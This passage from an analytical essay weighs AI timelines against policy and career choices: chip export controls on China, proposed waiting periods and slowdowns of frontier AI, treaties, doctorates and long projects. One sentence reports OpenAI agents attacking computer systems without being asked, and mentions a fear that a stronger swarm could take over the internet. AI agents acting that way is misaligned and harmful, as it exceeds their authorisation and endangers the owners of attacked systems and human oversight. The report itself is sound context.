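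*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, estimates how the computing power installed in the United States could compare with the total available to Chinese firms in two scenarios. In the looser scenario, Washington lets Chinese firms rent American computing power through large American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, Washington enforces the rules on renting and smuggling and withdraws licences to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip.

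| US computing power as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser policy | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict policy | 12 | 17 | 5 |

For any given growth in Chinese production, the strict policy leaves the United States further ahead in 2030. But critics of the controls argue that strictness itself causes the fast growth. If they are entirely right, the choice is between a strict policy with fast growth and a looser policy with slow growth, and both give a fivefold gap in 2030. So even on the assumption least favourable to the controls, tightening them helps the United States until about 2030 and harms it after that.

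### A break-even date

A simple calculation shows how late AI would have to arrive for the harm to outweigh the help. Suppose controls that start at date *s* bring a benefit of *a* a year until date *C*, when Chinese firms have as much computing power as they would have had without the controls. After that the controls cost *c* a year. If AI arrives at a later date *T*, the total is

total = *a*(*C* − *s*) − *c*(*T* − *C*)

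which is zero when

*T* = *C* + (*a*/*c*) × (*C* − *s*)

The table shows this break-even date if *C* is the start of 2030. The 2023 column represents the original controls, and the 2027 column represents a new tightening.

| Yearly cost compared with yearly benefit | Controls starting in 2023 | Controls starting in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 2044 | 2036 |
| Equal | 2037 | 2033 |
| Twice as large | mid-2033 | mid-2031 |

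New controls have an earlier break-even date because they have fewer good years before Chinese supply catches up. In the middle row, if AI will arrive at the start of either 2028 or 2045, the original controls are worth 5 in the early case and −8 in the late case. On average, they do more harm than good if the chance of late arrival is above 5/13, or 38%. For the new controls, the values are 1 and −12, so the threshold is only 8%. Somebody who puts the chance of late arrival at 20% could consistently approve of the 2022 controls and oppose adding new ones now.

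The tail matters this much only if the yearly cost never ends. If China would have built the same industry anyway five years later, the cost stops after five years. The original controls are then worth at least 7 − 5 = 2 however late AI arrives, so the late tail no longer affects the judgement on them. The new controls lose 2 after a late arrival instead of 12, and their threshold rises from 8% to 33%. Rhodium expects Beijing to continue its drive for self-reliance even if Washington never settles on one policy, which suggests that the controls brought Chinese production forward by a limited number of years. Nobody knows how many, and that number affects the result more than the exact shape of the tail does.

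Adding up years may also be the wrong measure. If all that matters is who has more computing power on the day AI arrives, tightening is good if AI arrives before 2030 and bad if it arrives later, whatever the values of *a* and *c*. The truth is probably in between, because chips are outdated within a few years but the researchers, customers and better models that a company gains in those years can last. A late arrival also allows time for larger shocks. Ord notes that by 2035 China may have invaded Taiwan and cut off the West's largest source of chips, which would make a separate Chinese chip industry much more important.

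Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, has been the best-known critic of the controls. He thinks they speed up China's move to self-reliance and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American technology. Supporters reply that dependence is worth little when Beijing is trying to end it. They add that the next few years matter most, because full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help, may be close and could give whoever gets there first a decisive lead.

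Rhodium treats that last claim as the fundamental question, since the effects of full self-improvement might also come gradually. The answer affects how much the late tail matters too. If the lead is decisive, an early arrival ends the contest before China's industry matures, and later drawbacks can be ignored. If the effects are gradual, AI research could be automated in 2027 with the two countries still competing on chips in 2037. Expecting automated research soon therefore doesn't by itself justify ignoring the later drawbacks.

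### When the decision moves the date

Export controls mainly affect who is ahead when AI arrives. A deliberate slowdown changes when it arrives, so it can't be judged with a fixed timeline. Let *E* be the chance that things go well if AI comes early, *L* the chance if it comes late, and *p* the probability of late arrival. The overall chance is

(1 − *p*) × *E* + *p* × *L*

Most safety work raises *E* or *L*, whereas a slowdown raises *p*. If a slowdown moves a share *m* of the probability from early to late arrival, the gain is *m* × (*L* − *E*).

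The gain depends on how good each scenario is to begin with, not on how much an hour of work could improve it. If *E* is 40% and *L* is 60%, moving 10 percentage points from early to late raises the overall chance by 2 points. If *E* is 0.1% and *L* is 10%, the same shift raises the overall chance by about 1 point, which is a large improvement on so small a chance. Pessimists with those numbers have a good reason to try to turn early scenarios into late ones, even though they had almost no reason to work on early scenarios when the date was fixed.

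This is why some people call slowing down the best hedge against early arrival. One reader of Ord's essay argued that the field puts too much into solving alignment and too little into gaining time, because the sooner AI comes, the less likely alignment is to be solved. The reader also found almost no research on AI's other problems that explained how to solve them if AI came soon. A slowdown helps with all of these problems, including any that nobody has noticed yet.

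The formula assumes that a delayed arrival is as safe as one that was always going to be late, but it may be less safe or safer. If governments hold AI back until 2035, the spare computing power that worried Kokotajlo could make progress very fast once the limits end. But governments that managed to hold AI back for years would have shown that they can control it.

Some forecasts, like the November one by Lifland and colleagues, leave out deliberate slowdowns, and whether to include them depends on the decision. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of arrival after 2032 if nobody slows AI down, and a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to push arrival past 2032. The full probability of late arrival is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37%. A funder planning around when AI will actually arrive should use the 37%, but a campaigner deciding whether to work for a slowdown should start from the 10%,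 because the other 27 percentage points depend on campaigns like theirs succeeding.

Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, reasons like the campaigner. Jurkovic expects superintelligence perhaps around early 2028 if there is no slowdown, and concludes that in many scenarios only a pause or a severe slowdown within 6 to 12 months would prevent a catastrophe. Most nontechnical people in AI safety are working on things that won't produce results by then, so Jurkovic advises them to press AI companies and the state of California for a slowdown instead. Jurkovic would lobby the federal government only after a major incident. Even a reader with a longer timeline could accept part of this advice, since a pause would need methods for measuring AI progress, and those methods would also be useful later.

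### How much time the current proposals would gain

Amodei thought a pause made little sense when people first called for one in 2023. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) explains that the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer. Amodei argues that researchers can learn a lot from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. On this argument, a slowdown could wait until 2026 without much loss, because researchers can learn more from an extra year now than they could have in 2023.

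Amodei became convinced that the time had come because AI had started to speed up AI research noticeably, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger new model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen it considerably. The government could also block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Amodei still opposes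 a complete pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first and the benefits are so great.

Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its own security and the model's alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on more capable AI.

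*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects with the AI Futures Project's model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's takeoff model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
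|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research continues during the delay. Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to each new model that could help build the next. But researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so each wait slows them by much less than its full length.

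None of this comes near the year or two that Amodei wants. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 days for each day waited, and a 60-day wait by 2.1. At the lower rate, a one-year delay needs a wait of about 174 days, and probably more, because the return seems to fall as waits get longer. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and Anthropic's 14 days to slowing down to 85. The training delay may still be worthwhile for the better security and as practice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether it was a real sacrifice or just a convenient break between training runs.

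A slowdown also has drawbacks. At Cook and Corlouer's discount rate of 2%, a year's delay lowers the value of success by about 2%. With an 80% chance of success, the delay is worthwhile if it raises that chance by more than about 1.6 percentage points. During the delay, people would also die of diseases that AI could have cured. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

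wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, fears something worse. Rapid progress depends on investment, investment depends on momentum, and a pause could destroy the momentum for good. In that case a delay meant to last two years might last decades. The argument is a serious one against stopping everything, but it has little force against a 60-day wait.

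### Slowing down without losing the lead

A lead of 6 to 12 months over China limits how far the United States can slow down alone. It leaves room for a waiting period that causes a delay of 2 to 5 months, but not for a slowdown of a year or two unless the lead grows or China slows down too. Amodei wants stricter chip controls for this reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei backs three bills on chips and argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. In a commentary for the think tank AEI, *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), the historian Hal Brands argues that an American slowdown has to come with serious efforts to secure Chinese restraint.

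The AI Futures Project would go much further, and in July proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far more than the American lead allows, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China is determined to race anyway, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it can without falling behind.

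Strict export controls and a long slowdown work poorly together. If yearly costs and benefits are equal, the break-even table shows the original controls becoming harmful if AI arrives after 2037, and new ones if it arrives after 2033. A slowdown lasting until 2040 would delay AI past both dates. A larger Chinese chip industry would also make it harder to check that China was keeping its side of an agreement. Supporters of both policies should therefore see the controls as a way to get an agreement within a few years, perhaps by offering to relax them in return, rather than as a lasting advantage.

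### Treaties, candidates and other slow work

Political institutions usually need far longer than these plans allow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Treaties are among the slowest measures to agree on, but much of the delay comes before the final negotiation. Scientists warned in 1974 that certain industrial gases could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed on a general framework in March 1985, researchers reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica two months later, and governments adopted binding limits in September 1987. An alarming discovery can greatly speed up the last step if the framework, the contacts and the science already exist.

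*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warns that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field deliberately, and asks the US government to support an international effort to build them. These tools include ways for one country to check what another is doing with its chips. Countries would need them for either an emergency agreement in 2027 or a treaty in 2035, so the case for starting work doesn't depend on the arrival date. The choice of which version to build does, because if AI arrives early, a rough method that works on today's data centres is more useful than a perfect one that takes eight years to develop.

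Supporting junior politicians, by contrast, is useful mainly if AI comes late. MacAskill and Taylor warn in their Forethought note that postponing all such work has drawbacks. How much a delay matters depends on the election calendar. The United States has just held its midterms, and the deadlines for candidates in the November 2028 elections mostly fall between late 2027 and the middle of 2028. Somebody could spend most of 2027 campaigning for a waiting period and still recruit candidates for 2028. By then they would know whether AI research was automated as early as Lifland and colleagues expect. Waiting another year after that would delay the work by two years, because the next congressional elections are in 2030.

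Some slow work is best done early, while it still looks pointless. Ord expects that by 2035 AI may have caused double-digit unemployment, and that the public may then accept regulation that no legislature would consider today. If politicians suddenly want a law, it will be much better if somebody has already spent years drafting it. Drafting can wait a year or two with little harm, and AI can already help with it. But trust between American and Chinese officials takes repeated meetings over years, and neither money nor AI can speed that up much. The two governments have begun to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and people who want a treaty in the 2030s have more reason to work on such contacts now than on the treaty's text.

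## A five-year project or direct work now: doctorates, books and changing course later

Individuals also have to decide whether to start projects that take years. Ord wasn't sure he should write *The Precipice*, his book about threats to humanity's survival, because advanced AI might arrive before the book could do any good. There was time, and he now thinks the book is one of the best things he has done. Afterwards he believed for a while that it really was too late for another book, but in his Forethought essay he argues that he had given this objection too much weight.

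### A book that takes five years

Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect. The author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication, and then wait another year or more for readers to act on it. Ord thinks there is about a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive in that time. If the book is useless in that case and otherwise as useful as hoped, it keeps about 80% of its expected value.

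If *q* is the chance that AI arrives before a project pays off, the project has to beat an alternative that pays off immediately by a factor of

1 / (1 − *q*)

With Ord's 20%, the book is worth writing if it is at least 1.25 times as good, but for someone who puts the chance at 80%, it has to be at least 5 times as good.

These thresholds are a little too high, because they compare the book with work whose whole benefit comes today. Someone who doesn't write a book will spend the five years on other work, and AI could arrive partway through that too. If the other work yields its benefits evenly over the five years and the yearly chance of AI arriving is constant, the thresholds fall to about 1.1 and 2.5.

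Ord thinks the best slow projects easily clear such thresholds. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he argues that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value, but that this matters little if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. By the formula, a tenfold advantage justifies the slow project until the chance of AI arriving first reaches 90%, and a hundredfold advantage until it reaches 99%.

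Ord's own example is Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate more to charity. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord thinks they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. Most new organisations never grow like that. If one in 200 achieves 2,000 times as much as its founder would have alone, and the rest achieve nothing, the average multiple is 10. That is still enough for Ord's argument, but a person choosing what to do should use the average, and has to guess it in advance.

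### The debate about doctorates

For many people who want to work on AI safety, the five-year project is a doctorate. Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which helps people find careers that do good, made a calculation much like Ord's in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (Lawsen, 2023). Metaculus forecasters gave a 41% chance that AGI would come after January 2029, about six years away, and a 9% chance that an AI had already met their definition. Excluding that 9%, a career delayed by six years would keep 41/91, or 45%, of its value. The delay would be worthwhile if it made the person a little over twice as effective.

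Lawsen didn't trust the forecast enough to rely on this, and argued that personal fit matters more than any timeline. Doctorates vary widely in how much the supervisor helps, how many classes there are and how closely the group works together. People vary just as much in how well they cope with the strain, and many shouldn't do a doctorate regardless of when AI arrives. A doctorate is also closer to a junior research job than to six extra years of school. Lawsen pointed to Collin Burns, who published a well-known alignment paper in only the second year of a doctorate. Some careers are practically closed to people without the degree, so skipping it means entering a different career rather than starting the same one sooner.

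Lawsen accepted that the early arrival of AI would weaken the case for a doctorate in one respect. If AI comes soon, developers will probably have built it by scaling up today's best models, which academics find harder to work on than company researchers do.

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, replied nine days later that the calculation understated the urgency because it treated a year of work as equally valuable whenever it happened before AI arrived. Todd expected the AI safety community to be growing by at least 10–20% a year when the danger came, so work on building that community would be worth 10–20% more for each year earlier it took place. Todd concluded that a year of work now could be worth 3 to 10 times as much as one a decade later. Compounding 10–20% over ten years gives only 2.6 to 6.2 times. Reaching 10 times needs growth of about 26% a year, which is possible, since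 Todd thought the community was growing by 40% or more at the time.

Over five years, growth of 10–20% a year divides the value of later work by 1.6 to 2.5. After multiplying by Ord's 80%, a five-year project keeps 32–50% of its value, so it has to be 2 to 3 times as good as direct work. The table gives this threshold for other forecasts.

| Chance that AI arrives within five years | No gain from working earlier | Earlier work worth 10% more a year | Earlier work worth 20% more a year |
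|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 8.1 | 12.4 |

If the direct work is spread evenly over the five years, the thresholds in the top row fall to 1.1, 1.4 and 1.9.

Ord also thinks that the neglect of AI safety today can matter more than the chance of finishing too late. He guesses that when a person's best option takes 5 to 10 years, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for timelines. With a threshold of 2 to 3, his guess would mean that the typical person's best slow option is 2 to 3 times as good as their best fast one. That seems plausible for people with an unusual opportunity but rather high for everyone else.

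Lawsen replied to Todd that several omitted factors favour later work. Research done just before AGI can draw on a much better picture of what AGI will look like. If a field grows mainly by adding junior people, those who can lead them become more valuable. And a doctorate doesn't delay a whole career by five years, because it mostly replaces the years when a person would have been least useful. Todd agreed that there were reasons for work to become more valuable closer to AGI. Neither estimated the net effect, so the 10–20% is better read as a plausible size for one factor than as a measured discount.

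Tristan Cook, co-author of the funding model described earlier, objected to Lawsen's title. Cook thought that because AI timelines had shortened, the ideal number of people doing doctorates had probably fallen, and anyone doing one should now need a better personal fit to justify it. Lawsen doubted that a community should plan its careers centrally.

Both can be right about the part they cared about. Suppose, as an invented example, that the value of a doctorate relative to direct work varies between people from a tenth to ten times, with each doubling covering the same share of people. When the chance of AI within five years rises from 20% to 50%, the relative value needed to justify a doctorate rises from 1.25 to 2, and the share of people who should do one falls from 45% to 35%. The community should then produce almost a quarter fewer doctorates, but nine people in ten should make the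 same choice as before. For most people, talking to a possible supervisor's students will be more useful than reading another forecast.

The length of the doctorate also matters. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* puts it at three to seven years, depending on the country, and recommends that people who mainly want skills or credibility consider direct work instead. It argues that they would learn faster in a job because they would get feedback more often than in weekly meetings with a supervisor. If AI has an even chance of arriving within five years, and the yearly chance is constant, a project that pays off after three years keeps 66% of its value and one that pays off after seven keeps 38%. An applicant worried about timelines could therefore deal with much of the problem by choosing a shorter programme.

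### Two years of study and the years that matter most

A master's degree raises the same questions, though it takes less time. In *Timelines to what?*, tlevin (2026) imagines a student who could start a two-year public policy degree in January 2027. The degree would make the student 40% more effective until the end of 2036, after which the rest of their record would matter more. If AI arrives at the end of 2033, going straight to work gives seven years of impact, and the degree gives the same total, from five years at 1.4 times the impact. With a full distribution of arrival dates instead of a single date, the degree comes out slightly ahead.

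tlevin thinks the date of AI's arrival is still the wrong thing to plan around, because people will make some of the most important decisions about AI before it and others after it. Greenblatt roughly endorsed a distribution that puts 15% of those decisions' importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The student would miss the 15% before 2029 but gain 40% of the 45% in 2029–2036, which is 18%, so the degree is still the better choice.

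The years after 2036 hold the largest share of the importance, but they don't affect this result because the student would be equally effective in them with or without the degree. If the 40% advantage lasted indefinitely, the gain would be 34%, and the chance of AI arriving late would count heavily in the degree's favour. The student therefore needs to ask how long the advantage lasts before asking how likely a late arrival is.

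Accounting for leverage reverses the answer. Citing Greenblatt's arguments for focusing on early arrival, tlevin gives work before 2029 three times the value of work in 2029–2036, and work after 2036 a third of the value of work in 2029–2036. With these weights, about 44% of the value falls before 2029 and 43% in 2029–2036, so the degree would have to double the student's effectiveness to be worthwhile.

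The factor of three comes from an internal survey in 2024 that asked a slightly different question, and tlevin says it may be totally wrong. But direct work is better whenever early work has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in 2029–2036, because the degree loses 15% times the leverage of the early years and gains 18%. That threshold is far easier to defend than a factor of three. The weaker assumption is that the student achieves nothing while studying. A part-time policy job during the degree could change the result more than any reasonable revision of the timeline.

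### Starting with direct work and switching later

These calculations all treat the choice as final. Delaney adds the option-value argument that switching from work on early arrival to work on late arrival is easier than the reverse, because a late arrival leaves time to make a new plan. The urgent work can then be the better first step even if late arrival is more likely, as with options A and B near the start.

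An invented decision tree adds the chance to learn more along the way. In January 2027, a person chooses between direct work and a slow project, such as founding an institute. They can switch once, in January 2029. They think there is a 40% chance that AI arrives early (before 2032) and a 60% chance that it arrives later. The payoffs are as follows.

| Plan | AI arrives early | AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
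| Direct work throughout | 10 | 0 |
| Slow project throughout | 0 | 20 |
| Direct work, then the project from 2029 | 2 | 18 |
| Project, then direct work from 2029 | 3 | 0 |

If the person could never switch, direct work would be worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 and the project 0.6 × 20 = 12. Now suppose that by 2029 the evidence makes it clear whether AI will come early or late. Each starting choice then has the following value:

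start with direct work: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 18 = 14.8

start with the project: 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 20 = 13.2

Direct work is now the better first choice, even though the project is worth three times as much to someone who can choose only once. With evidence this clear, the person ends up in the right work either way, so the two starts differ only in what the person could lose by getting there two years late. Starting with the project carries a 40% chance of losing 7, while starting with direct work carries a 60% chance of losing 2.

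Being free to switch is valuable only if the evidence could be strong enough to change what the person does. Suppose that by 2029 the evidence has moved the chance of early arrival only to 30% or 50%. In either case, someone who started with direct work would switch to the project. Starting with direct work would then be worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 18 = 11.6, slightly less than the 12 from starting with the project. Cook similarly found that small changes in a funder's forecast were worth very little.

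Economists have long studied choices that are hard to reverse. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to build on a natural area whose value is still uncertain. Building removes the chance to preserve the area after learning more, so the expected benefits of building must outweigh that loss too. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that can postpone an irreversible investment should usually wait until the expected profit is well above zero.

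The general condition is that the choice that is easier to reverse should come first if the expected gain from acting on later evidence is greater than the cost of the delay. For the career example with clear evidence, this becomes

*q* × (loss from starting direct work late) > (1 − *q*) × (loss from starting the project late)

where *q* is the chance of early arrival. In Arrow and Fisher's case it is obvious which choice is irreversible, because a valley that nobody has built on this year will still be there next year. A career has no such neutral choice. Somebody in direct work may lose the chance to found the institute, and somebody founding the institute may miss the only years in which direct work could have helped.

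Switching costs also mean that people with the same forecast should sometimes stay in different jobs. In the example, someone doing direct work in 2029 should stay if the chance of early arrival is above 69%, while someone running the project should leave only if it is above 87%. If both put the chance at 80%, neither should move. Dixit and Pindyck describe the same behaviour in companies, which may keep a plant open at prices too low to have justified building it.

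Such costs are another reason not to rework a plan after every new forecast. Wiblin (2026) recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that he made a video about why many experts had come to expect AGI later than they had a year before. By the time it came out, opinion had begun to swing back.

### When a late start costs too much

Delaney makes an exception for serial work such as building a community. Suppose the institute in the example would be worth 8 instead of 18 if it started in 2029. Starting with direct work is then worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.8, compared with 13.2 for starting with the project. Starting with the project becomes the better choice once a two-year delay reduces the institute's value by more than about 23%.

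Some slow work would lose much less than that. A book on a lasting question may be almost as good if the author starts two years later. But if a research field doubles in size every three years because each group of researchers trains the next, founding it two years late leaves it 37% smaller for as long as the doubling continues. A field that doubles every five years would be 24% smaller. A late start is also hard to make up in a government department, since an official who needs ten years to reach a senior post can't get there in eight by working on the right problem.

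Todd's own career shows a drawback of keeping options open. In 2016, soon after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, Todd publicly encouraged people to work on AI. But Todd kept building the effective altruism community, partly because it could later turn to whichever problem proved most pressing. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in May 2026, Todd almost regretted this. Many people who moved to AI in 2016 now hold senior positions at nonprofits, on safety teams or in government. Todd has since moved to AI too, but nobody starting now can have those ten years of seniority. The community did bring many other people into the field, though, so it isn't clear that Todd chose wrongly.

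Option value may even favour starting a doctorate, since, as Lawsen observed, dropping out of one is easier than dropping into one. A student who sees strong evidence that AGI will arrive early can leave within weeks, whereas a policy adviser who sees evidence that it will arrive late has to apply and wait for a place. But if the first convincing sign of AGI is its arrival, the student will have no time left to change course. People who learn that AGI is further off will always have time to act on the news, which supports Delaney's view, though how strongly depends on how much warning people will get.

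Skipping the degree can have drawbacks too. An independent researcher who replied to Lawsen had avoided a doctorate mainly because industry paid better, and was now looking for other ways to gain the prestige and research skills that a doctorate provides. The researcher still thought skipping it had been the right choice, because they could choose to learn only what alignment work required.

The decision tree also leaves out the credibility people may lose if AI doesn't arrive when they predicted. Ord expects some loss of credibility in 2027, because many news reports presented *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction when its authors meant it as an illustration. If working openly on early arrival made people trust the institute's founder less later, and this reduced the project's remaining value by only 15%, it would cancel the advantage of starting with direct work.

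But the damage comes mainly from what people say, and they can do urgent work without promising that AI will arrive early. A researcher who gives early arrival a one in four chance has nothing to retract if it doesn't happen. Ord also advises against giving up one's principles to please whoever currently runs the leading companies or the government, since different people may be in charge when AI arrives.

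### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours changed its strategy in 2025 because of AI timelines. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but had also researched careers in areas such as nuclear security and pandemics. It now focuses its new work on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, because it thinks AGI by 2030 is plausible and wants to influence AI before governments and companies settle on laws and norms. It called this a bet that might turn out to be wrong, and said it would revisit its priorities after 2025.

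80,000 Hours left itself some ways to return to broader career advice. It kept its older articles online, still lists work outside AI on its job board, and went ahead with a general career guide that it had almost finished. One reader still objected that thirteen years of refinement and trust had made it a place where people with many different concerns could find a career, and that new projects couldn't quickly replace it. The reader wanted 80,000 Hours to keep its name for the broad advice and start a separate organisation for AI.

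Staff replied that they had considered a separate website and might still create one, but that the real decision was how to use their existing people and programmes. Old articles can stay online at little cost, and researchers can return to a neglected subject, but readers who have gone elsewhere are harder to win back. Under the general condition above, the shift is easiest to defend where the organisation could reverse it later, and hardest where it allows a reputation built over more than a decade to decline.

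Todd's advice to individuals is less drastic. In May 2026 he described three scenarios to plan for. In one, companies automate AI research within a couple of years and AGI follows by about 2030. In another, shortages of chips and other obstacles delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods reach their limits and progress stalls, possibly for several decades. The longer AGI takes, the more people gain from building skills and trying different jobs.

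Todd thinks most people should feel some urgency but shouldn't act as if nothing beyond three years matters. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a podcast interview from the same month, Todd recommends planning over at least 5 to 10 years. The years that matter are those in which a person can have the most impact, and some of these may come after AGI. If AI spreads slowly, important work could remain for another 10 or 15 years.

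Todd argues that training can be worthwhile even over a short period, and gives the example of spending one year to become 20% more productive, which would make up for the lost year after four or five years. The exact figure is five years after the training ends. With only five years in total, the person would work for four years at 1.2 times their original productivity, producing the equivalent of 4.8 years of work, slightly less than the five they would have done without training. A 25% gain would break even, and Todd thinks many people can do better than that by retraining in machine learning or moving into policy.

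Training is much harder to justify after accounting for Todd's own point that earlier work is worth more in a growing field. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, the yearly chance stays the same after that, and earlier work is worth 10% more a year. A year of training that raises productivity by 20% then takes about ten years to make up for the lost year of work. If earlier work is worth 20% more a year, it never does. In a fast-growing field, a year of training is therefore usually a poor choice if it raises productivity by 20%, but usually a good one if it doubles productivity.

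People often have an option between long preparation and none. In a summary of the May interview, its interviewer, Qureshi, describes a way to move into AI work within months: a short course, conversations with people at the organisations one might join, a piece of work to show employers, and many applications. Organisations that 80,000 Hours surveyed were short of managers, accountants and people who can write for the public, as well as researchers. Somebody who already has those skills may not need a degree.

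### A student and a senior official with the same forecast

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd compares a new graduate with someone who has spent ten years working up to an influential government post. The official might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much. An undergraduate who has just started might not have graduated if AGI arrives in 2029, so there is very little they could do in that scenario, however neglected it is.

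The best year to aim for is the one in which a person's ability stops growing faster, in percentage terms, than the leverage of work on AI falls. In a quick spoken explanation, Todd suggests drawing one curve for rising ability and another for falling leverage, and looking for where they cross. That isn't quite right, because the crossing point depends on the units chosen. The table gives the yearly growth in ability that makes another year of preparation worthwhile.

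| Chance that AI arrives within five years | If earlier work is worth 10% more a year | If earlier work is worth 20% more a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 25% |
| 50% | 26% | 38% |
| 80% | 52% | 66% |

A student who becomes 10 times as able over ten years improves by 26% a year, and one who becomes 100 times as able improves by 58%. With Ord's one in five chance, the student should keep preparing in either case, though only narrowly if the gain is tenfold and work is worth 20% more for each year earlier it is done. With an even chance of AI within five years, a hundredfold gain still justifies preparing, but a tenfold gain no longer clearly does. The official's influence might be growing by 3% a year, which is too little in every row, so the two can agree on every probability and still be right to choose differently.

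The calculation exaggerates the difference between preparation and useful work by treating them as separate. Junior officials write briefings that ministers read, and doctoral students publish papers. Growth also slows as people rise, so the student should reconsider every year or two. The multiples of 10 and 100 are guesses about people who succeed, and many graduates who join a government never reach an influential post. If only half do and the rest gain nothing, the average gain falls from a hundredfold to about fiftyfold, or growth of 48% a year, which is still enough in the first two rows.

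A person's age affects which late arrival dates for AI matter to their plans. A 20-year-old student will be 39 in 2045, probably near the height of their influence. A 58-year-old official will have retired, so AI arriving then gives them no reason to put off anything they could do this year. Ord's advice fits both. He says people who are well placed to achieve something now should keep at it, and people with a rare chance to build an institution or rise to influence over a decade shouldn't abandon it because AI might come first. He warns that someone whose project becomes obsolete will feel foolish about the lost years, but says this doesn't show the decision was wrong.

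Ord compares the situation to that of a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts soon and earthworks to divert the lava in case it erupts later, and the same people don't have to do both. The official can spend 2027 on emergency plans in case advanced AI arrives early, and can also hire the student, who will still be there if it arrives late.
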